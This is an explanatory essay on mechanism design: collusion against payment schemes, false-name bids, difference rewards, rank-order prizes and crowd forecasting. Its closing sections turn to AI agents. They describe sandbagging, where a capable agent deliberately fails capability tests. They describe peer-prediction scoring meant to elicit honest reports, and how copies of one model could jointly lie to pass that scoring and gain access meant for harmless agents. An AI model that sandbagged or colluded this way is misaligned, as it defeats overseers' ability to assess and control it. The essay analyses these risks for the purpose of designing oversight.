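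Two members acting together can defeat the scheme. The table shows each member's net gain when members 2 and 3 exaggerate how much they value project B.

| Reports by members 2 and 3 | Winner | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 and $2 (honest) | A | +$2 | $0 | $0 |
| $20 and $2 | B | $0 | −$2 | +$2 |
| $6 and $20 | B | $0 | +$6 | −$2 |
| $20 and $20 | B | $0 | +$6 | +$2 |

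If only member 2 lies, project B wins, but member 2 pays $8 for a project worth $6 to them. If members 2 and 3 both report $20, B would still win if either report were removed, so neither member pays anything. The group ends up with a project worth $8 instead of one worth $10. The deal needs no enforcement. Once member 3 has reported $20, member 2 gets $6 whether or not they keep their side of the bargain, so they have no reason to back out.

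Green and Laffont (1979), in *Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that adjusting the payments can't prevent manipulation by groups. In their setting, any scheme that always picks the best option and makes honesty each member's best choice, whatever the others report, must use payments of this kind. The designer can only add an amount to each member's payment that depends on the other members' reports, and no choice of those amounts solves the problem.

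### Where the payments go

The $8 that member 1 pays has to leave the group. Suppose members 2 and 3 split it instead, receiving $4 each. Member 3 could then raise its report from $2 to $3.90. Project A would still win, but member 1 would owe $9.90, and the other two would collect $4.95 each.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, credit Vickrey with showing that no trading scheme can always produce the efficient result, make honesty each trader's best choice whatever others report, and do without outside money. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget by requiring only that honesty be best on average. Each member receives the expected benefit of their report to the others, who provide the money. Members can't change what they owe by changing their own reports, so they have no new reason to lie. However,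 some may expect to lose by taking part, so the scheme works best in a team that nobody can leave.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns people who can refuse to trade, like Erika, who is selling the piano, and Peter, who wants to buy it. Suppose the piano is worth 0.3 to Erika and 0.8 to Peter. One way to make honest reporting best for each of them, whatever the other reports, is to have Peter pay the value Erika reports and Erika receive the value Peter reports. Peter then pays 0.3 and Erika receives 0.8, so somebody else has to provide the missing 0.5, which is the entire gain from the sale.

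A subsidy is still needed when honesty is required only on average. When each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula gives a smallest possible average subsidy of 1/6. This equals the average gain from efficient trading, so the outsider would spend as much on average as the trades create. Without a subsidy, the buyer and seller can each name a price and split the difference. The best equilibrium of this scheme captures 84 percent of that gain, and no other voluntary scheme without a subsidy does better on average.

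The result depends on values that can fall anywhere in a range. If the piano could only be worth 1 or 4 to Erika and 0 or 3 to Peter, a fixed price of 2 would bring about every worthwhile sale.

### One participant with several names

Someone who can register twice doesn't need an accomplice. Member 2 could open a second account, report $20 from each account, and get project B without paying.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied this problem in internet auctions, where a bidder may need only another e-mail address to create a new identity. In a version of their example, a collector values each of two stamps at $7, and a dealer offers $12 for the pair but nothing for a single stamp. If the collector bids under one name, they win both stamps and pay $12, the pair's value to the dealer. If they bid for each stamp under a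 different name, each name wins its stamp and pays $12 − $7 = $5, for a total of $10.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for such sets of goods can always give them to whoever values them most and also make honest bidding under one name the best strategy. Suppose two collectors want one stamp each and value it at $7, while the dealer still offers $12 for the pair. The auction can't charge either collector much more than $5, because a collector who valued the stamp at just over $5 would also have to win and wouldn't pay more than that. One collector using two names could therefore get both stamps for about $10. To remove the incentive to use two names, the auction must charge no more than about $10 to a collector who bids $14 for the pair under one name. But then a collector who values the pair at only $11 can bid $14 and outbid the dealer, who values it at $12.

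The trouble comes from bidders like the dealer, who want the goods only as a set. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if every bidder regards the goods as substitutes, bidding under a second name brings no advantage and losing bidders can't conspire to win. Bidders can still conspire to keep the price down. For example, in an auction for a single item, someone willing to pay $8 can agree to stay out so that a friend willing to pay $10 gets it more cheaply.

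### Credit for what each member adds

Designers can use a similar calculation to reward actions instead of reports. A difference reward is the group's result minus the result it would have had without that member:

Dᵢ = G(all members) − G(all members except i)

Here G is the group's result. Member 1's net gain of $2 in the choice between projects was such a difference, because the group's best option was worth $10 with member 1 and $8 without. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed difference rewards for groups of learning programs.

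Suppose three robots search two sites worth 10 and 6, and each site counts once however many robots visit it. Two robots go to the site worth 10 and one goes to the site worth 6, so the group scores 16. If just one of the two robots at the richer site were removed, the score would still be 16, so each of them earns 0. If the robot at the other site were removed, the score would fall to 10, so that robot earns 6.

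If each robot instead earned the full value of the site it visited, all three would go to the site worth 10, much as the five forecasters crowded onto home demand. Under difference rewards, three robots at that site would each earn 0, and any one of them could earn 6 by moving. A robot can't affect the score the group would have had without it, so any move that raises its reward raises the group's score by the same amount. Paying every robot the whole group's score would also give each a reason to help, but in a large group a learning program could hardly tell its own effect from everyone else's.

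The guarantee holds only when one robot moves at a time. If the robots discover a third site, worth 1, either of the two robots at the richest site can gain 1 by moving there. But if both move at once, nobody searches the richest site, and the group's score falls from 16 to 7. Difference rewards can also leave a joint opportunity unused. If a new site is worth 20 but needs two robots, neither has a reason to go there alone. If both go, each earns 20, so a sponsor who paid in cash would owe 40 for a result worth 20. The overpayment doesn't matter if the rewards are just numbers in a training program.

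Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divide the group's result exactly. To calculate them, a designer lets the members join one at a time, credits each with what they add on arrival, and averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [G(members before i, plus i) − G(members before i)]

The sum runs over the n! orders. Two robots are at the site worth 10. The one that comes earlier in an order adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 5 on average. The robot at the site worth 6 always adds 6, so it receives 6. The three credits add up to the group's score of 16.

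Shapley credit divides the group's score exactly among its members, which can weaken the incentive to spread out. Suppose the third site is worth 4. A robot that moved there from the richest site would raise the group's score from 16 to 20, but its own Shapley credit would fall from 5 to 4, while its difference reward would rise from 0 to 4. Shapley credit also gives people a reason to invent members. If two operators each have a robot at the richest site, one could register a fictitious robot there and collect two-thirds of the 10 instead of half. Under difference rewards, extra robots at that site earn nothing.

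To use difference rewards, the designer must compute what the group would have achieved without each member, which takes one extra calculation per member. Shapley values require the result of every possible subgroup. Three robots form eight subgroups, including the empty one, and 20 robots form more than a million. Designers of large groups therefore usually estimate the values by sampling some of the orders in which members could join.

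The calculations are easy when the sites have known values. They are much harder for the software team, because perhaps nobody knows what four members would have produced without the fifth. An employer who knew could pay each member what they added, and all five would choose full effort. Holmström's theorem applies because the employer sees only the team's total output. People who train language models face a similar problem when they must decide which steps or agents deserve credit for a result.

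Paying people for their exact contribution can do harm if the pay rewards the wrong result. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, cites Wells Fargo, where strong but poorly targeted bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Paying each manager for the exact number of accounts they added would still have rewarded the fraud.

### Prizes for the best performer

A judge who can't measure what people contributed may still be able to tell who did better. In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed prizes that depend only on rank. Suppose two programmers compete for $2,000 and the loser gets nothing. As in the software team, effort e adds e thousand dollars of output and costs e²/2 thousand. Luck also affects output, and the difference between the two programmers' luck is equally likely to be anywhere from −$1,000 to +$1,000.

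Each extra $100 of output then raises a programmer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth $100. Both programmers therefore choose an effort of 1, the efficient level. Together they produce $2,000 on average, enough to pay for the prize. If luck varied twice as widely, effort would affect the chance of winning half as much, and the prize would have to be twice as large to induce the same effort.

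Ranking people also filters out luck they share, since a slump that lowers everyone's sales by the same amount doesn't change who sold the most. Holmström concluded in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that competition is useful only for extracting information in this way.

Rank-order prizes also give programmers a reason to sabotage each other, because lowering a rival's output by $100 improves a programmer's chance of winning as much as adding $100 to their own. Suppose that destroying s thousand dollars of the rival's work costs s² thousand dollars. Each programmer then destroys $500 worth, the point at which destroying another dollar's worth costs a dollar. Their chances of winning stay even, but each programmer's output falls by half, to $500, and each has spent $500 on effort and $250 on sabotage.

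Withholding help has a similar effect. In his lecture, Holmström cites later work by Lazear on how comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. For example, the two programmers could agree to do nothing, and a judge who saw only their ranking would not notice. Each would then have an even chance of winning $2,000 without working. That chance is worth $1,000 on average, compared with the $500 each would net by competing honestly.

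A smaller prize reduces sabotage but also effort. In this example, the net value (the value of the output minus the cost of effort and sabotage) is highest with a prize of about $667. Each programmer then works a third as hard as would be efficient and destroys about $167 of the other's output. The net value is about $83 per programmer, compared with $500 if neither could sabotage the other.

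## Models: rewards that keep a crowd's information diverse

Several researchers have built models to find out which rewards would keep a crowd from herding as the five forecasters did.

In a simulation by Hong and colleagues, each member watched a few attributes of the world and kept a table of which prediction had paid best for each combination of attribute values. Watching an attribute cost a fixed amount per round, so members dropped any that didn't earn back that cost. They tried new attributes at random, and in some runs they could copy the whole table of a better-paid member. A correct prediction earned either a fixed amount or an equal share of a fixed pot split among everyone who was correct. The majority's prediction was most accurate when members shared a pot and couldn't copy one another.

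Mann and Helbing simplified this model. The outcome Y is either up (+1) or down (−1), and depends on n factors:

Y = sign(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ)

Each factor xᵢ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the others, and βᵢ is its weight. Each member watches one factor, free of charge, and votes the way it points. Members then copy those who earn more. If ρᵢ is the share of members watching factor i and Rᵢ is the reward for watching it, the share changes at the rate

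ρ̇ᵢ = ρᵢ(E[Rᵢ] − Σⱼ ρⱼE[Rⱼ])

The sum is the average member's expected reward, so a factor gains watchers when its expected reward is above average and loses them when it is below. This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. Under this equation, a factor that nobody watches stays unwatched, because there is nobody to copy.

### Three rewards and five factors

Suppose there are five factors, with weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The heaviest factor is wrong about the outcome only when both middle factors and at least one light factor oppose it. That happens in 3 of the 16 combinations of the other four factors, so the heaviest factor alone predicts the outcome 13 times in 16. A middle factor is right 11 times in 16, and a light one 9 times in 16.

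A fixed reward for each correct vote again draws everyone to the heaviest factor, and the group is right 81 percent of the time. The group is always right if members instead spread out in proportion to the weights, because the vote then reproduces the weighted total. This puts a third of the members on the heaviest factor, two-ninths on each middle one and a ninth on each light one.

Mann and Helbing compared three rewards for a correct vote, where z is the share of members who vote correctly:

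- fixed: f(z) = 1
- market: f(z) = 1/z
- minority: f(z) = 1 if z is below one half, and 0 otherwise

The market reward divides a fixed pot among everyone who was right. Suppose the pot holds $100 per member, and members start out divided among the factors in proportion to the factors' weights. A member watching the heaviest factor then earns $116 on average, one watching a middle factor $98, and one watching a light factor $80. Members therefore abandon the light factors, and they stop switching when 56 percent watch the heaviest factor and 22 percent watch each middle one. Because 56 percent is a majority, the heaviest factor still decides every vote, and the group is right no more often than under the fixed reward.

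Minority rewards pay members only when the majority is wrong, which happens 3 times in 16 when nearly everyone watches the heaviest factor. A member watching a middle factor is right in all three cases, one watching a light factor in two, and one watching the heaviest factor in none. If the other four factors start with equal small shares, members leave the heaviest factor until slightly more of them watch the two middle factors combined than watch the heaviest. From then on the majority is always right, so rewards stop. The shares don't have to match the weights exactly, since shares of 32, 22, 22, 12 and 12 percent also give a perfect vote.

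| Reward | Shares watching each factor | Average member right | Majority right, 5 factors | Majority right, 10,000 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0% | 81% | 81% | about 51% |
| Market | 56, 22, 22, 0, 0% | 76% | 81% | about 65% |
| None (equal attention) | 20% each | 66% | 88% | about 80% |
| Minority | for example 33, 22, 22, 11, 11% | 70% | 100% | near 100% |

### Ten thousand factors

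The figures in the last column come from Mann and Helbing's simulations with randomly drawn weights, except the one for fixed rewards, which is calculated for weights spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single factor out of 10,000 is almost no help in predicting the outcome, so a crowd that observes only the factor with the largest weight does little better than chance.

The other results follow from how closely the vote tracks the weighted total. With many factors, if the correlation between the two is r, they have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π. If members divide evenly among the factors, the correlation is √3/2, so the group should be right about 83 percent of the time. Under market rewards, members spread out over only the heaviest tenth of the factors, which account for 27 percent of the variation in the weighted total. If they divide among those factors by weight, the correlation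 is 0.52 and the group should be right about 67 percent of the time. Both accuracies are close to those in the simulations, where market rewards did worse than dividing the crowd evenly.

Mann and Helbing conclude that stock and prediction markets probably neglect many factors that are weak individually but informative together. Their model offers limited support for this because its "market" splits a pot equally and its group decides by majority vote, while a real market produces a price and lets traders choose how much to stake. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who observes a neglected factor profits on average whenever the price doesn't yet reflect it.

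The result for minority rewards is more robust within the model. Raising or lowering the cutoff from one half always reduced accuracy. With a cutoff of 60 percent, some members earn rewards when the majority is already right, and with 40 percent, members earn nothing for being right when the majority is narrowly wrong. In small groups, minority rewards still beat the alternatives on problems with up to ten times as many factors as members.

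In Mann and Helbing's model, if a few members of an ideally spread crowd move from one factor to another, the factor they joined yields no reward, the one they left yields the most, and the rest yield about half that much. Members therefore have a reason to undo the change. The reward changes too abruptly at the ideal point for the standard test of stability, so the proof covers only a shift between two factors and small disturbances spread over all of them.

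### Paying a minority that may not be honest

A reward that stops when the group succeeds is hard to use for routine work. In their simulations, Mann and Helbing rescaled the rewards at every step to keep the average member's pay constant. If a crowd was wrong on one question in 100, and just under half its members were right on that question, a sponsor would have to give each winner slightly more than $200 to keep average pay at $1 per question. Without such prizes, and if watching a factor cost anything, members of a crowd that was always right would stop watching, and accuracy would fall until the rewards covered the cost again. Mann and Helbing expect members to move on to unsolved problems instead, which might suit scientists but not a company that needs a profit forecast every year.

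Their members also cannot misreport, since each must vote the way their factor points. Hong and colleagues allowed more freedom, and noted that someone sharing a pot may prefer to predict the less likely outcome because fewer winners would split the money. This temptation is stronger under minority rewards. Only people who oppose a mistaken majority earn anything, so voting against the majority is always the most profitable choice.

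Suppose nearly everyone in the five-factor example watches the heaviest factor. Someone who also watches it but votes against it wins 3 times in 16, as often as a member who watches a middle factor and more often than one who watches a light factor. If half the crowd did this, their votes would cancel out the other half's. A person could also open two accounts, have one always vote up and the other always vote down, and collect a prize whenever the majority was wrong, without watching any factor.

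The sponsor must also learn the right answer eventually. Mann and Helbing exclude matters of taste and questions whose answers never become known. The sponsor can't treat the majority's verdict as the right answer, because then nobody in the minority would ever be right. Even if researchers will eventually settle a scientific question, members might wait years to find out whose methods were worth copying.

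### Rewarding corrections to the group's forecast

Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, build on a reward called feedback, which they and Long Wang introduced in 2025 in *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence*. In the earlier model the outcome Y is a number, a weighted sum of factors, and the group's forecast Ŷ is the average of its members' opinions. Member A, whose opinion is Y_A, earns

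Y_A(Y − Ŷ)

If the group's forecast is too low, members with higher opinions earn more, and if it is too high, members with lower opinions do. Suppose the factors are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A member who watches factor i and reports c times its value expects to earn c(aᵢ − Kᵢ), where aᵢ is the factor's true weight and Kᵢ is its current weight in the group's average. The member can therefore expect to profit if the group gives the factor too little weight and to lose money if the group gives it too much.

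In an example with three factors whose true weights are 3, 2 and 1, members who are penalized by the square of their own error all watch the heaviest factor and report three times its value. Each member's average squared error is 2² + 1² = 5, and so is the group's. Under feedback, members would then earn nothing for watching the heaviest factor, because the group's average already gives it full weight, and they would gain by moving to the other two. They could end up with a third of the crowd on each factor, reporting 9, 6 and 3 times its value. The group's average would then be exactly right, although the average member's squared error would have risen from 5 to 28.

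Feedback closely resembles a difference reward. In a crowd of N members, setting A's opinion to zero would raise the group's squared error by

2Y_A(Y − Ŷ)/N + Y_A²/N²

The last term is tiny in a large crowd, and the first term is feedback times a constant. Members therefore earn roughly in proportion to how much they improve the forecast, and the sponsor doesn't have to recalculate the group's result leaving out each member in turn.

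Wang and colleagues apply the same formula to majority votes, with Y and Ŷ each equal to +1 or −1. Members earn nothing when the group is right. When it is wrong, those who were right gain and those who were wrong lose, in proportion to the strength of their opinions. At the ideal spread in the five-factor example, everyone earns zero and has no reason to switch factors. The market reward would still pay $116 for watching the heaviest factor and $80 for watching a light one.

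The penalties also make the trick with two accounts useless, because one account loses what the other gains. But they discourage people from joining, because whenever the group is wrong, the wrong side has the greater total strength of opinion, so members together lose more than they gain. A sponsor would have to pay members a flat fee as well, which wouldn't affect who copies whom.

The proof that feedback works for majority votes tracks this loss. Let V be the average loss per member and f the expected reward from a given way of voting. Under the replicator equation,

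dV/dt ≈ −Var(f)

V therefore keeps falling until every voting method in use earns the same reward. The group is always right when V = 0. The variance is also zero if everyone uses the same method, however bad, so some members must keep trying new ones. In the simulations, a member about to copy someone had a 2 percent chance of adopting a random method instead. Crowds of about 10,000 members became almost perfectly accurate on problems with 10, 50 and 100 factors.

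Members in this model can't see the tally before they vote. Someone who could see it would do best to vote against it as strongly as the rules allowed, because they would gain whenever the group was wrong and lose nothing when it was right.

### When the outcome depends on a combination

No reward can help a crowd whose voting procedure can't express the right answer. In the earlier example, a product ships on time only if two departments pick the same technical standard. Suppose each standard is equally likely and each crowd member watches one department. Let x₁ and x₂ be +1 for standard A and −1 for standard B, so the total vote is K₀ + K₁x₁ + K₂x₂, where a positive total predicts on-time shipping and a negative total predicts a delay. The total must be positive for both A, A and B, B. Adding those two totals gives 2K₀, so K₀ must be positive. But the total must also be negative for A,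 B and B, A, and those two totals also add to 2K₀, so K₀ must be negative. No value of K₀ meets both conditions, so the vote can't be right in all four cases.

A vote in two stages can solve the problem. Nine people form three groups of three, and a majority of the groups decides:

- In group 1, one member votes yes if department 1 chose A, one votes yes if department 2 chose B, and one always votes yes.
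- In group 2, one member votes yes if department 1 chose B, one votes yes if department 2 chose A, and one always votes yes.
- In group 3, everyone always votes no.

| Departments' choices | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B, B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A, B | yes | no | no | no |
| B, A | no | yes | no | no |

Feedback alone doesn't lead a crowd to such an arrangement. In simulations of two-stage voting, crowds given only feedback did no better than chance on problems like this one, because the feedback rewarded and punished members even when their votes hadn't affected their group's verdict. Wang and colleagues therefore give feedback only to pivotal members, those whose group would change its verdict if their opinion were removed or counted twice. With about 10,000 members in 101 groups, crowds given this feedback were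 right 92 to 97 percent of the time on four problems with two factors each.

Harder problems need more stages. When the outcome depended on the product of six factors, the best arrangement with two stages was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for three stages and 90 percent for four. With more than two stages, a member earns a reward only if their opinion could change the verdict at every stage below the final vote, so each extra stage makes rewards rarer and learning slower.

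The resulting crowd has the same structure as a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. Rewarding only pivotal members serves the same function as backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each unit contributed to an error. Wang and colleagues also suggest that their model helps explain why election campaigns concentrate on swing voters. The comparison with campaigns is loose, because pivotal members in the model are penalized for pushing the group toward a wrong answer, while campaigns court swing voters whether or not they are right.

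Crowds also do not always need several stages of voting to handle combinations. A member of Hong and colleagues' crowd who watched both departments could record in a table that matching choices lead to success. If most members did so, a single vote would be enough. Layered voting is useful when nobody can watch both departments or doing so takes too much effort.

### When members decide in turn

All these crowds vote at once, but people who decide in turn can herd by copying earlier choices. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) reports such herding among people rewarded for individual accuracy.

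*Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* proposes a reward scheme for members who choose in turn between two options. Let *q* be the probability that a member's private evidence points to the right option, and let *Q* = *q*/(1 − *q*) be the corresponding odds. The sponsor divides the reward for a correct choice by *Q* for each earlier member who chose the same option. If *a* members have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, each following their own evidence, the odds in favor of A are *Q*^(*a*−*b*) to 1, but the reward for correctly choosing A is smaller than the reward for correctly choosing B by the same factor, *Q*^(*a*−*b*). The two effects cancel, so the next member also does best by following their own evidence.

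Suppose private evidence is right two times in three, so Q is 2, and the first person to choose the right option earns $100. Three people have chosen A and nobody has chosen B. The odds in favor of A are 8 to 1, but a correct choice of A now pays $12.50. A fourth person whose evidence points to B puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favor of A. For that person, choosing A is worth $10 on average and choosing B is worth $20. Under a fixed reward of $100, A would be worth $80 and B $20, so the fourth person would ignore their evidence and copy the others. If all members of a group of 25 follow their own evidence, the majority is right 96 percent of the time.

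To set the reduction exactly, the sponsor must know how hard the question is. But in the model, a wide range of reductions beat a fixed reward, especially in large groups and on easier questions. Too large a reduction can drive people to choose against good evidence and leave the majority less accurate than a fixed reward would. Paying people extra for following earlier choices always made the majority less accurate. A sponsor who doesn't know the difficulty could start with a small reduction and increase it gradually.

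With Q = 2, the scheme pays out at most $200 in total, however many people take part. But it gives latecomers little reason to do research. After seven people have chosen A and three have chosen B, consulting private evidence raises the next person's expected reward by only about 25 cents. The model avoids this problem by making evidence free and fixing the order in which people decide. If people had to pay for evidence and could choose when to act, they would have reason to act early, and latecomers might not gather any evidence.

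## Theory: AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown

The schemes for people depend on members wanting the reward. Designers of AI groups can't be sure that agents want it, because an AI agent's preferences come from training and nobody knows exactly what they are. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends mechanism design to such agents. In its model, the designer is uncertain about every part of an agent's type: its preferences, the actions it can take, what it can find out and, in a group, what it believes about the other agents.

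AI agents act as well as report. A purchasing agent that names the cheapest supplier may then place the order. A scheme must therefore make it best for the agent both to report honestly and to follow its instructions. It must also deter the agent from combining a false report with disobedience, for example by pretending to be weak so that it is loosely supervised, then doing something nobody thought it could do.

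Rewards, on the other hand, may be easier to provide. If they are just numbers in a training program, the designer can make them as large as necessary without having to balance a budget.

Bergemann and colleagues read "AI preferences" in two main ways. Taken literally, they are motives that training has reinforced in the agent. The other reading comes from economics, where a preference can simply describe consistent behavior. If an agent always picks A over B, B over C, and A over C, an economist can describe it as maximizing something, whatever goes on inside it. This reading requires stable choices but not motives. An agent whose choices change when someone rewords the prompt has no single preference that a reward could offset, and Bergemann and colleagues suggest treating their results as conditional on the prompt.

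### Abilities that agents can hide but not fake

A capable agent can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak agent can't pass a test that is too hard for it. Whether test scores are still useful depends on how agents' aims vary with their abilities.

Suppose a company sets a spending limit for a purchasing agent. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent can see the right amount but prefers to overspend by a fixed sum, and the company wants to minimize the average squared error. If the agent can handle any purchase and wants to overspend by $300, the company's best limit is $700. If a weaker agent can handle purchases only up to $750 and wants to overspend by $200, the best limit is $750. If the company tested agents' ability and set these limits based on the results, the stronger agent would gain by deliberately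 failing. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if stronger agents are always more biased, testing is useless, and the company can do no better than to set one limit for everyone.

If the stronger agent wanted to overspend by only $100, its best limit would be $900. It would then have a reason to show what it could do, and the weaker agent couldn't imitate it. When bias falls as ability rises, testing works as well as knowing each agent's type in advance.

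### Scoring agents on one another's reports

With two or more agents, the designer can use each one's report to check the others, as peer prediction does for people. Bergemann and colleagues give agent i the reward

rᵢ = Λ[2βₜ(s) − Σ βₜ(s′)²] − uₜ(a, θ)

Here t is the type that agent i reports, s is what the other agents report, and βₜ(s) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to s. The sum covers every possible s′. The term uₜ(a, θ) is what the actions a are worth to type t when the state of the world is θ, and Λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The formula applies if everyone follows instructions. The designer forbids all other actions, which the model represents as a reward of minus infinity.

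The bracket is a quadratic scoring rule applied to the beliefs that the report implies. The last term cancels an honest agent's own stake in what happens, leaving only its score. The scheme needs one further condition:

βₜ ≠ βₜ′ for any two possible types t and t′ of the same agent

An agent of type t that claims to be t′ loses an average of Λ Σ(βₜ(s) − βₜ′(s))² in score. Let δ be the smallest such sum of squares, and let M be the most that two types can differ in how they value the same outcome. If Λ is at least M/δ, honesty is an equilibrium, and the designer can get the agents to carry out any plan they are capable of.

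In a version of the paper's example, two agents each run one test on a software update and then decide whether to install it on their own servers. Half of all updates are safe, and these pass both tests. An unsafe update fails one of the two tests and is equally likely to fail either. The company wants both agents to install every safe update and no unsafe ones, but each agent prefers to install every update.

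Call an agent H if its test passed and L if it failed. An H agent thinks that the other is H with probability 2/3, while an L agent is certain of it. The formula gives these scores, in multiples of Λ:

| Agent's report | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 for reporting H and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for reporting L. An L agent gets 1 for reporting L and 7/9 for reporting H. Both do better by telling the truth. The company then orders installation only when both report H, and its decision is always right.

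### What the scores require

The designer has to know what each type believes. If an H agent actually believed that the other agent was H with probability 90 percent, it would expect 0.71 for reporting H and 0.80 for reporting L, so it would lie. In this example, an H agent does better by lying whenever that probability exceeds 5/6.

Rewards may also have to be very large. The beliefs of H and L agents are far apart, so Λ never needs to be more than 4.5 times M. But if one type gave the other agent a 50 percent chance of being H and another type gave it 51 percent, Λ would have to be 5,000 times M. The designer can set Λ that high without spending anything, but it deters lying only if the agent responds to it in proportion.

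The scheme also requires agents to choose their reports separately. If both always report H, each earns 7/9, more than the 2/3 that honest agents average, and they install every unsafe update. This isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could earn 1 by switching to L, but agents that can commit to a joint plan could still keep to it. Bergemann and colleagues leave schemes that deter collusion to future work.

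Using several copies of one model raises a further difficulty, though this is an inference from the formula and not a result in the paper. The condition compares the possible types of a single agent, so two copies can have identical beliefs without breaking it. It does break if a copy with harmful aims would expect the same of the others as a copy with harmless aims would. Claiming harmful aims and claiming harmless aims would then earn the same score, so the score would give the agent no reason to be honest.

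Copies might instead know that they all share the same aims. A harmful copy is then certain that the others are harmful, and a harmless one is certain that they are harmless, so the condition holds. But two harmful copies that both claim to be harmless would get the top score, just as honest copies would, and would go undetected because their reports match. If only one confessed, its score would drop from Λ to −Λ. By both lying, they would also get whatever access the designer had meant for harmless agents.

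### Setting opposed biases against each other

Bergemann and colleagues' second multi-agent scheme ties each agent's reward to the gap between their actions. Suppose two purchasing agents should each spend $1,000, but agent 1 wants to overspend by $100 and agent 2 wants to underspend by $200. The company doesn't know the right amount to spend or either agent's bias, but it knows that agent 2's bias is always opposite to agent 1's and twice as large.

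If the company fined both agents equally for disagreeing, a heavy fine would bring them together at about $950, halfway between their preferred amounts. To bring them together at $1,000, it must penalize agent 2 more. With D = a₂ − a₁, the difference between their spending, the paper's general formula gives these rewards for this case:

r₁ = −D²/(3η) + D²/2

r₂ = −2D²/(3η) + D²/2

The company chooses the small positive number η. Each agent also loses the square of its distance from its own preferred amount. When η = 0.1, the only equilibrium is for agent 1 to spend $1,015 and agent 2 to spend $985. If agent 1 spent slightly less, it would save 170 points per dollar in penalties but lose 170 points per dollar by moving away from its preferred $1,100. If agent 2 spent slightly more, it would save 370 points per dollar in penalties and lose the same amount by moving away from its own preferred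 amount. Neither agent therefore gains by changing its spending.

The $30 gap reveals the agents' biases. Dividing it by η gives $300, the difference between the biases, and since one is twice the other and opposite, they must be +$100 and −$200. The company doesn't have to do this calculation, because the penalties grow with the gap at just the rate needed to offset each bias. Only an error of half the gap remains for each agent. A smaller η conveys the same information through a smaller gap:

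| | Agent 1 spends | Agent 2 spends | Gap | Gap/η | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link | $1,100 | $800 | $300 | – | 50,000 |
| η = 0.1 | $1,015 | $985 | $30 | $300 | 450 |
| η = 0.01 | $1,001.50 | $998.50 | $3 | $300 | 4.50 |

In general the loss is η²(b₂ − b₁)²/2, where b₁ and b₂ are the biases, so it approaches zero as η does. The scheme works for any known continuous curve on which one bias falls as the other rises and both are zero at the same point.

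It is much less useful when the biases don't lie on that curve. If agent 2 wanted to underspend by only $100, the same rewards would leave both agents spending about $33 too much, however small η was. If both wanted to overspend by $100, as two copies of one model might, there would be no gap between them and so no correction. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on a curve, and leave open how best to link rewards when they don't. Agents that could compensate each other would also gain jointly by agreeing to spend about $950 each.

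### Letting a biased monitor set the rules

A company might instead have a weaker agent (the monitor) supervise a stronger one (the purchasing agent). Suppose the monitor knows the purchasing agent's bias but not the right amount to spend, and itself wants to overspend by $100. The purchasing agent either has no bias or wants to overspend by $300. The table gives the company's average squared error under three levels of authority for the monitor, calculated from the paper's formulas.

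| What the monitor can choose | 5% chance that the purchasing agent is biased | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the agent | 4,500 | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Which amounts the agent may spend | 5,700 | 8,700 | 33,000 |
| The agent's rewards | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A monitor that sets rewards can remove the purchasing agent's bias, but it replaces that bias with its own. Using a monitor is therefore worthwhile only when the purchasing agent is likely enough to be biased.

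Bergemann and colleagues show that a restricted menu of rewards can remove both biases. If the monitor misstates the purchasing agent's bias, the chosen reward sometimes leads that agent to place an extreme order, say for $1,600. The monitor dislikes this more than it likes the $100 of extra spending, so it does best to tell the truth. But the proof assumes the monitor never makes an honest mistake. By the same formulas, a monitor that underestimated the bias by $50 would trigger the extreme order 5 percent of the time.

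### Do AI agents respond to incentives?

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that a model handing out subtasks is like an employer. It can't see everything that its sub-agents read or compute, and their goals may differ from its own. An agent that secretly works against its instructions is a case of moral hazard, where the employer can't see what a worker does. An agent that behaves well to win trust and abuses it later is a case of adverse selection, where the employer can't tell what kind of worker it has hired. Economists have remedies for both, such as bonuses and monitoring for moral hazard and screening for adverse selection.

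In the paper's example, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and without a find the mine yields $500. Hard work therefore raises the average yield by $500. If the owner offers a $100 bonus for a find, a miner who works hard receives $67 on average, which is $33 more than one who doesn't. The bonus therefore motivates hard work if the extra effort costs the miner no more than $33.

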